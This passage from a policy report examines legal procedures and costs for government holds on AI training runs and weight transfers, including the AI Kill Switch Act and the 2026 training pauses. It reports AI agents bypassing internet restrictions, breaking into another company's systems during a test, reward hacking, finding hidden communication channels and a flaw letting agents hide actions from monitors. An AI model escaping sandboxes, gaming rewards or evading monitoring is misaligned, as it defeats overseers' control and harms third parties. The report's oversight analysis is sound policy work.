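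Anthropic could restore Fable within a day of the controls ending because it had kept the weights and only had to turn the service back on. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether officials could catch a weight transfer in time. Lutnick's letter covered sending the models abroad, but no report mentions a transfer that it stopped. The letter also did not order Anthropic to stop any training. A training halt as long as the controls, 18 days, would have stretched a 29-day run to 47 days, and on 12 June nobody at the company could have known whether to plan for 18 days or six months.

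## How a hold would be reviewed, ended or appealed

The Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 order before any judge ruled on it, so no American court has yet ruled on an AI hold. In similar cases about disability benefits, racing licences and bank presidents, courts have often let the government act first and hear the other side afterwards, as long as the hearing came soon enough to matter.

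### Acting first and hearing later

Under the US Constitution, the government may not take anyone's property without "due process of law". The leading case on what this requires is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. Cowen explains in a summary of the case, also titled *Mathews v. Eldridge*, that a state agency reviewed his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him he was no longer eligible. He objected in writing, but the agency stopped the payments.

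The Court held that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of a better one; and the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. According to an encyclopedia article, also called *Mathews v. Eldridge*, anyone who won at the later hearing received all the missed payments.

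These factors resemble the terms of the expected-cost rule, but they help decide how much procedure a company should get, not whether to stop it. A 13-minute weight transfer would finish before a hearing could take place, so requiring one first would defeat the hold. With a month-long training run, an official usually loses very little by calling the developer first, so acting without warning is harder to justify. Also, no one can restore lost training time the way the government could repay Eldridge's benefits.

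*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned an interim suspension. A urine test found a drug in a horse that had raced at a New York track in June 1976. The trainer, John Barchi, said he was innocent and took two lie-detector tests that supported him, but the racing authorities suspended his licence for 15 days. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no deadline for it. The racing board could take another 30 days after the hearing to decide, and the suspension stayed in force in the meantime.

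The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing because it had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had at least been negligent. At that stage an expert's test result was enough, "although untested and not beyond error". The suspension was still unconstitutional, because Barchi was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove its case.

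A technical finding, such as a sensor reading that indicates undeclared training, might therefore be enough for a first hold despite the known error rates. A ten-day hold with a hearing in the third week would have the same defect as Barchi's suspension, because the hold would end before the hearing. A two-day hold leaves little time for a hearing, but a hearing becomes important if officials want to extend the hold. Barchi gave investigators his side of the story during the 16 days between learning of the test and losing his licence. Officials could give a developer a similar chance before stopping a training run.

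In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much longer delay. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days.

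The justices unanimously accepted the possible 90-day wait. They considered how much the delay would hurt Mallen, why the government needed it, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. An independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. The indictment had also damaged his reputation, so the suspension was unlikely to damage it much further.

Neither of these points would usually apply to AI. A flag from monitoring software is not an indictment, and news of a hold might be the first sign of trouble that a developer's customers and investors see. An authority should therefore not assume that 90 days is safe, but it could probably justify more time by getting independent approval early. *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) concerned a campus police officer who was suspended without pay after being arrested and charged. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the arrest and charges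 had already served the purpose of a hearing before the suspension, which was to make sure there were reasonable grounds for it. A judge's review of the government's evidence within a day could serve the same purpose for a hold.

All these people had property at stake, such as a licence or a job. A developer clearly has a property interest in chips it owns or has paid to use. Its claim is weaker when it wants to send weights abroad, because the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a dispute over imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The developer could argue that it owns the weights or has a signed contract, but it might still get less protection than it would for a domestic training run.

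### The right to see the evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know the case against it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace used by the US Navy. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, ordered it to stop building, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that Ralls was entitled to notice of the action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence.

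This right would have been useful to Anthropic in June 2026, when it needed the details of the jailbreak to test whether other models could do the same tasks. *Ralls* does not settle how quickly officials must hand over their evidence during a short hold. Classified evidence can stay secret, so a developer might never find out that an intelligence agency had confused the recipient of a transfer with a similarly named company.

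### What limits court review

Companies can usually ask a federal court to cancel an agency's decision because it was arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code excludes decisions under the export statute from this review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, though judges rarely accept the second argument unless the excess is plain. The exclusion would have mattered in the Fable case, because the complaint that an order was an overreaction to a minor flaw is hard to frame as either argument. *Ralls* is more encouraging for companies, because the court heard the due process claim even though the investment statute also bars courts from reviewing the President's decisions.

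Secrecy also makes a hold harder to challenge. An is-informed letter is confidential, so a customer who loses access may not know which power the government used. If a case reaches court, the judge may read classified evidence without showing it to the company's lawyers.

Time would probably be the most common obstacle to challenging a hold in court. Mallen sued on 6 February 1987, and the trial judge blocked his suspension only 11 days later. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 1988. A ten-day hold would have expired before even the first ruling.

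Once a hold has ended, a judge will often dismiss the case as moot because there is nothing left to order. Mallen's suspension still had some legal effect after a jury convicted him and a state official put his bank into receivership, so his case was not moot, but an expired hold would normally have no legal effect.

Judges make an exception for wrongs that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for the courts to review it fully, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same party will face it again. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short, so almost any interim hold would meet the first condition. A large developer that trains several models a year could probably meet the second. A start-up that went out of business during its only hold could not, and a customer such as Legion, which dropped its case when Fable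 returned, might struggle to do so.

The *Ralls* court applied this exception to the CFIUS order that had stopped construction. That order lasted only about two months before the President's order replaced it, so the ruling is a useful precedent for interim holds.

Under a separate rule, a lawsuit can continue after the government ends the restriction being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that his case was over. The Supreme Court let him continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Commerce's letter of 30 June reserved the power to restore the controls on Anthropic, so a court might have let a challenge to them continue.

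### The free-speech objection to stopping publication

American courts may treat a hold on open release as a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. They presume that such orders are unconstitutional, but have occasionally allowed one. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A competitor's release of similar weights could defeat a hold in the same way.

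It is uncertain whether weights are speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence, partly because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. It would be harder for a developer to make that argument about weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and people value the file mainly for what it makes a computer do.

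A court might reasonably decide that publishing weights has some protection as speech but that the government may regulate what the weights do. A hold based on a model's tested ability to break into computers would then have a fair chance of surviving, unlike one based on the model's political answers, where officials would be objecting to what it expresses.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, is a good guide to procedure. Under that ruling, a state board that wanted to stop a film had to prove that the law allowed it. The board also had a short, fixed time to either license the film or go to court, where a judge had to decide promptly. To keep a hold on open weights in place under the same rules, the government would have to sue the developer within days instead of waiting for the developer to appeal. Officials should probably follow this procedure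 even before the courts decide whether weights are speech, because they would need to do little more than be ready to defend the order.

The objection is much weaker for a private transfer to one customer, and weaker still for a training run. A developer could argue that training a model is a step towards publishing it, but the same argument would apply to buying the chips.

### The AI Kill Switch Act as a written procedure

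Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders through the department's cybersecurity agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

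The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

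Read literally, this definition leaves out new models. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. The department might treat every version of Claude as one system, or change the definition in one of the annual updates the bill requires.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that one of these incidents has occurred:

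- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during structured testing do not count. Only the second trigger requires a minimum amount of harm. The fourth is so broad that an official could try to apply it to an AI office assistant that deleted the wrong files.

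The order must be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary can require the company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the system from answering requests, or shut it down. The department must consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or disabling one ability, when it writes its rules. A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check its compliance and report to Congress.

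The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while it waits. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal, so a company could be offline for a week without receiving a reply. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill has no equivalent of section 4821, so the court could presumably apply the ordinary standards of review.

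An order under the bill has no expiry date. The Secretary need not give the company written reasons, and the court has no deadline. The bill guarantees notice and a chance for a hearing before a fine, but not before or after an order, which might cost the company far more. *Barchi* suggests this could be a constitutional problem if a shutdown lasted for weeks.

Breaking the general rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in revenue from the system would lose all of it in 25 days. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, though the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the order.

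The bill would cover few of the transfers and training runs that an interim hold is meant for. The Secretary could issue orders only after certain incidents, and a suspicion that a recipient is a front for a foreign army is not one of them. A model still in training would usually fall outside the bill because it has no customers or revenue. The bill's list of possible orders is not exhaustive, so after an incident the Secretary might be able to forbid a company to copy its weights elsewhere.

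Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, as Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast both point out, because it began during a test. The department could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents broke into another company's systems. That reading is sensible, but the bill should state it.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that the June order shows why the bill is needed. He says the government had to use a "blunt trade instrument" that left it to choose between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. This is a strong argument, and the bill would improve on the June order by naming its triggers, allowing narrower restrictions and setting a deadline for reconsideration.

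Lieu also overstates what the bill does. A Secretary who thought a shutdown proportionate could order one immediately, although Lieu describes a response that restricts first and shuts down only when nothing less will do. A jailbreak that researchers discover in testing isn't clearly a covered incident, yet his office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, which is a different question from whether a cabinet secretary should be able to order its use.

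Adam Thierer, who criticised the administration's secret testing framework, also opposes this bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he argues that the OpenAI system was told to find weaknesses and did so, which raises real security concerns but does not show that the government needs a kill switch. Lieu argues from much the same facts that it does, because a system that does this much damage without malice could do more with it. Lieu's argument is stronger, because a break-in harms a company about as much whether or not the intruder was following instructions.

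Thierer is more persuasive when he doubts that officials could act in time. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but an attack could be over within hours. The duty to keep a working off switch would help more, since the developer could use it at once. Thierer also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety, and that the law would burden American developers without binding Chinese ones.

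He worries most about abuse. He says a government kill switch over any information technology is "extraordinarily dangerous" in the wrong hands, and he raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Reason notes that Congress abandoned a similar proposal for the internet in 2010, partly because of such fears. The bill's triggers do not mention what a system says, but the fourth is so loose that a hostile official could use it as a pretext. A narrower definition and a fixed end date would reduce the danger without removing the emergency power.

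The bill had not passed by early December 2026. In October, PRIA's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, listed 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no votes. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had reached no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain. If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

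### An illustrative timetable

No law contains the timetable below. It combines parts of the precedents, and the exact numbers of days are a matter of judgement.

| Time since the start | What happens | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | An automatic system pauses a flagged transfer. A flagged training run continues under observation unless it is already doing harm | A flag defined in advance |
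| Within 24 hours | An official signs an order and sends the company written reasons, or the pause ends | Specific grounds to suspect this transfer or run |
| Days 2 to 7 | Examiners inspect the model, the records and any recipient, and the company answers the evidence | Nothing more |
| By day 10 | An independent decision-maker hears both sides and may renew the hold for up to 30 days. Otherwise it ends | Probable cause to expect serious harm |
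| By day 40 | The decision-maker may renew the hold once more, for up to 30 days | New evidence that serious harm is more likely than not |
| Day 70 | The hold ends, whatever the evidence, unless another law supports a lasting restriction | The standard in that law |

Examiners could let the activity proceed at any stage, with or without conditions. The longest possible hold is shorter than the 90 days in *Mallen* because, unlike in that case, no grand jury would have examined the evidence.

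**The automatic pause.** California law once had a similar pause for new car dealerships. As described in *New Motor Vehicle Board v. Orrin W. Fox*, the law required a manufacturer to notify nearby dealers of the same brand before opening a dealership. If one protested within 15 days, a state board had to postpone the opening until it had held a hearing and decided. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1978. For AI, a transfer to an unapproved destination would be a better trigger for a pause than a competitor's protest.

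An official who has to write down the grounds for a hold within a day cannot easily invent better ones later, and the company learns what it has to answer. The FDA's 30 days for explaining a clinical hold would be far too long here, since many training runs would be nearly finished by then.

A week is enough for the technical review to check who owns a recipient or to compare a training run with its declared size, though perhaps not to test a new model thoroughly. British investigators get the same initial period for suspicious payments. If the company withholds records, the independent decision-maker could pause the deadline until the company produces them. Officials should not have that power themselves, because they could prolong the review by declaring every answer incomplete.

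Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who issued the order also reconsiders it. Someone outside the department would be more likely to notice a weak case. A judge would be independent but might not understand the technical evidence, and many of the engineers who do understand it have worked for the developer or its rivals. The best compromise seems to be a judge with a technical adviser who has told both sides about their past employers.

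The standard of proof rises with the length of a hold because longer holds cost more. If the first ten days cost the $70 million in the earlier training example, another 30 days would cost three times as much. If those extra days averted the same harm, the threshold would rise from 12% to 30%.

For a weight transfer, the threshold would still be below 1%, so officials could hold a suspicious transfer for months if the arithmetic were the only test. The main reason for the timetable's higher standard is therefore fairness to a company that has answered every question, but that standard would let some dangerous transfers through. Legislators who are more concerned about catastrophe could reasonably choose a lower standard for transfers at day 10, such as a suspicion that the company's answers have not removed.

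The government should bear the burden of proof at every stage of a hold, because a company can rarely prove that a model is harmless. In *Mallen*, the Court expected that an agency in doubt would leave the suspension in place, and warned that a hasty decision might therefore hurt the banker. If a hold is instead lifted when the government is in doubt, a short deadline favours the company.

The effect of a missed deadline matters for the same reason. Under the Kill Switch Act, the order stays in force if officials do not respond. A rival proposal, the American AI Security Act, would give the government 30 days to review a new model, and perhaps 30 more, and would allow deployment if the review was not finished in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ending a hold automatically when the deadline passes gives the authority a strong reason to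 employ enough examiners. This is riskier for transfers of weights, because a backlog could let a dangerous transfer go ahead, so a duty judge might be allowed to extend the hold once, by 48 hours.

**Cleared advocates.** *Ralls* does not give a company access to classified evidence. In some national-security cases, British courts appoint special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret material and argue for the excluded party. Once they have seen it, they generally cannot discuss it with that party, so they may miss an innocent explanation that the company would have spotted. An advocate could still question whether the source was reliable or the recipient had been correctly identified. Clearance can take months, so the government would need a standing group of cleared lawyers and engineers before the first hold.

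**Limits on renewal.** Each renewal should require evidence that the examiners lacked at the previous stage, and officials should not be able to start a new hold on the same facts. Otherwise they could let one order lapse and immediately sign another. With no limit on the number of renewals, temporary denial orders against Mahan Airways continued for 16 years.

**Compensation.** A company could recover documented losses, up to a limit, if the decision-maker finds that the official lacked specific grounds when signing the order. This would be a middle course between paying for every hold that ends in release, which would reward companies whose poor security caused the delay, and paying only for holds based on bad faith, which would help almost nobody. Compensation cannot restore a lost lead over competitors, but a company could still pursue a claim for it after the hold ends, which would allow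 a judge to rule on whether the order was lawful.

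## How a hold would be carried out and what it would cost

After an official signs an order, engineers at the developer or its compute provider have to carry it out. For a training run, most of this is routine, because they already stop and restart runs after hardware failures. It is harder to stop a run quickly, to convince an outsider that it has stopped, and to keep the cost down if the suspicion behind the order was wrong.

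### Stopping a training run

A hold on a training run would go roughly like this:

1. The order reaches someone at the developer who is on duty and has the authority to stop the run. It identifies the run and the saved copies it covers.
2. Engineers save a checkpoint, which usually takes minutes.
3. They stop the job, including any copies of the model that are working on tasks on other machines.
4. They preserve the weights, logs, code and settings, and turn off automatic deletion.
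5. They leave the chips idle or give them other work.
6. The developer confirms in writing that it has complied, and examiners check.
7. If the examiners release the run, engineers load the checkpoint, run a short test and resume.

Stopping a training run after an alarm can take longer than planned, even when the company wants to stop it. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A government order would remove the confusion about whether to stop, but the stopping mechanism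 could still fail, so developers should test it in advance.

Saving a checkpoint before stopping a training run avoids losing any work. But if the model is already attacking other systems, engineers should stop the run at once and fall back on the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, this loses an average of half an hour of training. On 100,000 chips, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $100,000, far less than the other costs of a hold.

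Examiners may want older checkpoints too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had started collecting rewards without properly doing its tasks. Engineers resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned to do this. A developer that kept only its latest checkpoint could not have done the same, so a hold should forbid deleting earlier ones.

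The developer should also give examiners a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, which is a short code computed from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so examiners can confirm that the run resumed from the checkpoint they inspected.

An authority can more easily decide when a run may resume if the developer has already written down why it believes the run is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company wants this documentation to eventually become "safety cases", the detailed arguments from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries, though it acknowledges that matching their rigour will be difficult. An authority could ask for such a document when a run starts, since writing one from scratch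 might take longer than the hold.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some frontier training in 2026 and restarted most of it within weeks. These pauses are the best evidence that developers can carry out the steps above.

| | What stopped | How long | What the company disclosed about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" from meeting new security standards, but no figure |
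| OpenAI, same announcement | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August, with no start date given | No figure |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October, or up to 11 days | No figure |

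Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns a score) were still awaiting human review, and others were awaiting an improved monitor.

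The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the September pause lasted 11 days. The count apparently starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the run in which the agent had reached the chatbot. According to Business Standard, the company decided to pause its other work only afterwards, so most of the paused work probably stopped for less than 11 days. OpenAI decided never to resume the original run.

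OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) that during the pause it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and hidden ways for agents to communicate, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before restarting. During a hold, examiners with similar access and tools could learn a good deal in 11 days.

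But none of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI wrote that its August pause "did not halt all research", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued. The companies mostly describe reinforcement learning, so the pauses are weaker evidence about pretraining. There is no obvious technical reason pretraining would be harder to restart, but it may tie up more chips in a single job.

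A voluntary pause is easier to carry out than an imposed one because the company decides what to stop and when. OpenAI, for example, moved its safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first. It also knew which workloads it was worried about. An outside official without that knowledge might have to stop a much larger part of the company to be sure of stopping the right workload. OpenAI voluntarily told the government of its plans when it delayed Astra in early August, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

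An imposed hold might come the week before a launch, on a run that the staff believe is safe. They would have less reason to help the examiners and might not know when they could restart. An imposed hold would therefore probably be more disruptive than the voluntary pauses. Those pauses may also be shorter than the public would want, because a company bears all the losses from its own delay but only part of the harm from an attack on somebody else.

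### Stopping a transfer

A developer holds a weight transfer by keeping the file where it is. During a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. On such a system, the developer only has to refuse an exception for the flagged destination. It should also list any other copies the recipient could access, such as one in a shared data centre.

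If the transfer has already started, engineers cut the connection, and the developer has to block every route to the recipient. A recipient that already has three-quarters of a one-terabyte file could receive the last quarter in a little over three minutes at ten gigabits per second. The examiners should also ask the recipient to preserve whatever arrived.

Someone also has to decide what to tell the recipient. An honest customer needs to know that its delivery is delayed, and can help by sending ownership records or proof of its security. A dishonest one might use the warning to try to get the weights another way or destroy evidence. The sensible default is to tell the recipient that the transfer is under review, unless the examiners have specific grounds for secrecy.

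If the examiners release the transfer, the developer sends the file whose fingerprint they recorded. A lasting refusal requires a separate legal power.

Encryption could reduce the delay that a hold adds. The developer could send an encrypted copy of the weights in advance and keep the key needed to decrypt it. Once the hold ended, the developer would only have to send the key, which is a few dozen bytes and takes a fraction of a second to transmit. This would suit a launch in 20 data centres, where much of the delay comes from moving the files. It would be a poor choice for a recipient that might steal the key, since the recipient would already have the encrypted copy.

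### What an authority could confirm

A compute provider can tell an authority whether it has cut off a customer's access to chips. If the developer owns the chips, inspectors can visit, read the job records and check the power meter. They could confirm fairly quickly that 100,000 chips were idle.

A hold is much harder to check when the chips have moved to other work. A developer could rename the held run and continue it, and inspectors could not detect the switch from the power meter. They could compare the new job's code and starting weights with those of the held run. That requires access to the developer's systems, and a company might reasonably worry about showing its newest methods to people who could later work for a competitor.

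Even an honest developer's records may be incomplete. In a review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported fixing the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. Examiners should therefore compare the developer's logs with a source that its agents cannot alter, such as the compute provider's billing records.

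Inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy of the weights, or chips at an undeclared site. A signed statement from a senior executive would prove little, but it would help by exposing the executive to punishment for lying. Its value depends on how likely a lie is to be discovered.

### The Compute Pause Button

One response to these blind spots is to build the controls into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a set number of operations. Most of its authors work independently, and one belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

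The plan proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues has three parts. The chips themselves would enforce limits, such as a cap on how many operations they perform or how many other chips they connect to. A global registry would track chips from the factory to the user. Laws and international agreements would limit how many chips companies could make, who could buy them and what the owners could do with them. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the plan is liable to fail if any of the three is missing.

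They mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible starting limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would reach it in just under three days. To keep the limit from going out of date, they suggest lowering it when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computing. They chose to limit operations on the assumption that a run's size is a usable, if indirect, measure of its danger. They prefer this limit to tests for dangerous abilities because such tests may miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

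The proposal does not assume that governments are willing to do this or that the technology is ready, and it says some of the hardware needs more research. It therefore lists what needs to be built, and could not be used to stop a training run today.

It also differs from an interim hold because it would stop every run above the limit, even if no particular run was under suspicion. Some of the same hardware could still enforce a hold. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would need a fresh authorisation from time to time to keep working, and an authority could stop a run by declining to renew it. But if chips needed a new authorisation every week, the authority would wait three and a half days on average for the old one to expire, which is too slow for an emergency. A remote shutdown would be faster, but an intruder who gained control of it could turn off a country's AI chips.

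### Measures short of a full stop

Officials could let a training run continue under observation. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot. In reinforcement learning, much of a run's computing is inference, because the model has to attempt tasks before anyone can score its attempts. If inference makes up half of a run on 100,000 chips, monitoring at 20% would use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, or about $6.7 million over 14 days at $2 per chip per hour.

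The remaining risk is that the monitors miss something or people respond badly. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its 30-minute rule for staff starts only after that alert. A model could do a lot of damage in that combined hour. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Monitoring works best when the monitor can block an action without waiting for a person.

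An official could also cap the computing power a run uses, for example by allowing it 25,000 of its 100,000 chips. In 14 days, the run would then complete what would take three and a half days at full speed. A cap slows the growth of the model's abilities and frees the other chips for different work. It does little about a model that is already dangerous, because an agent can attack another company using only a small number of chips. Engineers may need time to reconfigure a run for fewer chips, so it may be simpler to let the run continue at full speed to an agreed checkpoint and stop there.

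An authority could allow weight transfers to named recipients, much as Commerce did with access to Mythos 5 in June. Each additional recipient is another place from which the weights could leak. If every recipient had a 1% chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 10 recipients and 39% with 50.

The authority could also require the developer to keep the weights at a secure site and let the recipient use the model remotely. A hospital network that needs help during an attack could then start work without receiving a copy of the weights. This greatly reduces the risk of theft, but the recipient could still misuse the model's answers or use them for distillation. Remote access also doesn't help a recipient that has to work offline, such as a laboratory whose network has no internet connection.

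### The cost of stopping the wrong run

If a hold stops a harmless run on 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, the idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over 14 days. The $70 million in the earlier decision rule is this figure rounded up.

The price is an assumption, as actual rents depend on the type of chip, the length of the contract and how scarce chips are. The 14 days would cost $34 million at $1 an hour, about $101 million at $3 and $168 million at $5. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but it loses the use of chips it could have rented out. If the cluster draws 140 megawatts and power costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, switching the chips off would save at most $235,000 a day in electricity, or about 5% of the rental value.

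Giving the chips other work reduces the loss far more. The cost is then

cost = chips × hourly price × 24 × days × (1 − r × v)

where r is the share of the chips that the developer reassigns and v is the value of their new work compared with the training. If 70% of the chips move to work worth 80% as much, the 14-day cost falls from $67 million to about $30 million. A large company with customers waiting for answers could probably do better than this. A start-up that had rented the chips for a single run might have nothing else for them to do. If its run needed 29 days and its rental lasted 30, a 14-day hold would also prevent it from finishing unless it could find more chips.

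Missing a launch could cost more than the idle chips. If the new model would have brought in an extra $10 million of profit a day, and the company never recovered the lost fortnight, the delay would cost another $140 million. The total would be about $207 million, three times the figure in the decision rule. But if the launch schedule had enough slack to absorb the hold, this loss could be close to zero. A company that wants the hold lifted quickly has an incentive to claim the larger loss, so examiners should ask for the launch plan it had before the hold.

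Missed contract deadlines are easier to verify, because the contract states the delivery date and any penalty. Staff costs depend on whether people can do other work during the hold. In its spring security drive, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, two weeks of their time would be worth about $2.3 million. Their work was useful, though, so counting the full amount as a loss would be wrong.

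No company in these episodes published the cost of its pause. The closest figure is an estimate from outside experts, who told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate did not include the cost of idle chips or delayed products.

### Costs that do not appear on the bill

A hold gives an advantage to competitors that the rule does not cover. These are mainly foreign, since competitors under the same law face the same risk of a hold. If a developer with a one-month lead loses 14 days, its lead shrinks by almost half. The public also loses if the developer catching up is less careful. This is a serious objection to frequent holds but a weaker one to a rare hold, since the order of the leading companies can change for many other reasons.

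Customers may also switch to foreign developers if they fear that the government could interrupt their supplier. A hold on training should worry them less than the June order did, because they could keep using existing models. They might still hesitate to sign a contract for a model that an official could delay. No one appears to have counted customers who left an American developer for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

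False reports are another danger. A competitor can send a tip in an afternoon, and if it leads to a hold, it could cost the target $4.8 million a day. Authorities could require tipsters to sign their reports and disclose their interests, penalize knowingly false claims, and refuse to order a hold on a competitor's word alone. Overly severe penalties might discourage honest engineers from reporting real dangers, so employees would need separate protection.

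The authority would also need staff. If it examined 100 holds a year and each took five people ten working days, it would need about 23 full-time examiners, assuming 220 working days per person. At $250,000 each, they would cost about $5.7 million a year, not much more than the cost of leaving the chips for a single large run idle for one day. Hiring more examiners to finish reviews faster would therefore be good value if the government could find them, but developers compete for the same people and can usually pay more.

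| Cost | Who bears it at first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | The developer that owns or has rented them | Calculation from an assumed price |
| Closer monitoring | The developer | OpenAI's estimate of the computing used |
| Staff moved to other work | The developer | Anthropic's count of engineers, without a cost |
| Late products and missed contracts | The developer and its customers | No published figures from the 2026 pauses |
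| Advantage to rivals | The developer, and the public if the rival is careless | Argument, not measurement |
| Customers moving abroad | Developers in the country with the rule | Argument, not measurement |
| False reports | The company reported and the authority | Prediction from incentives |
| Examiners | Taxpayers | Calculation from assumed staffing |

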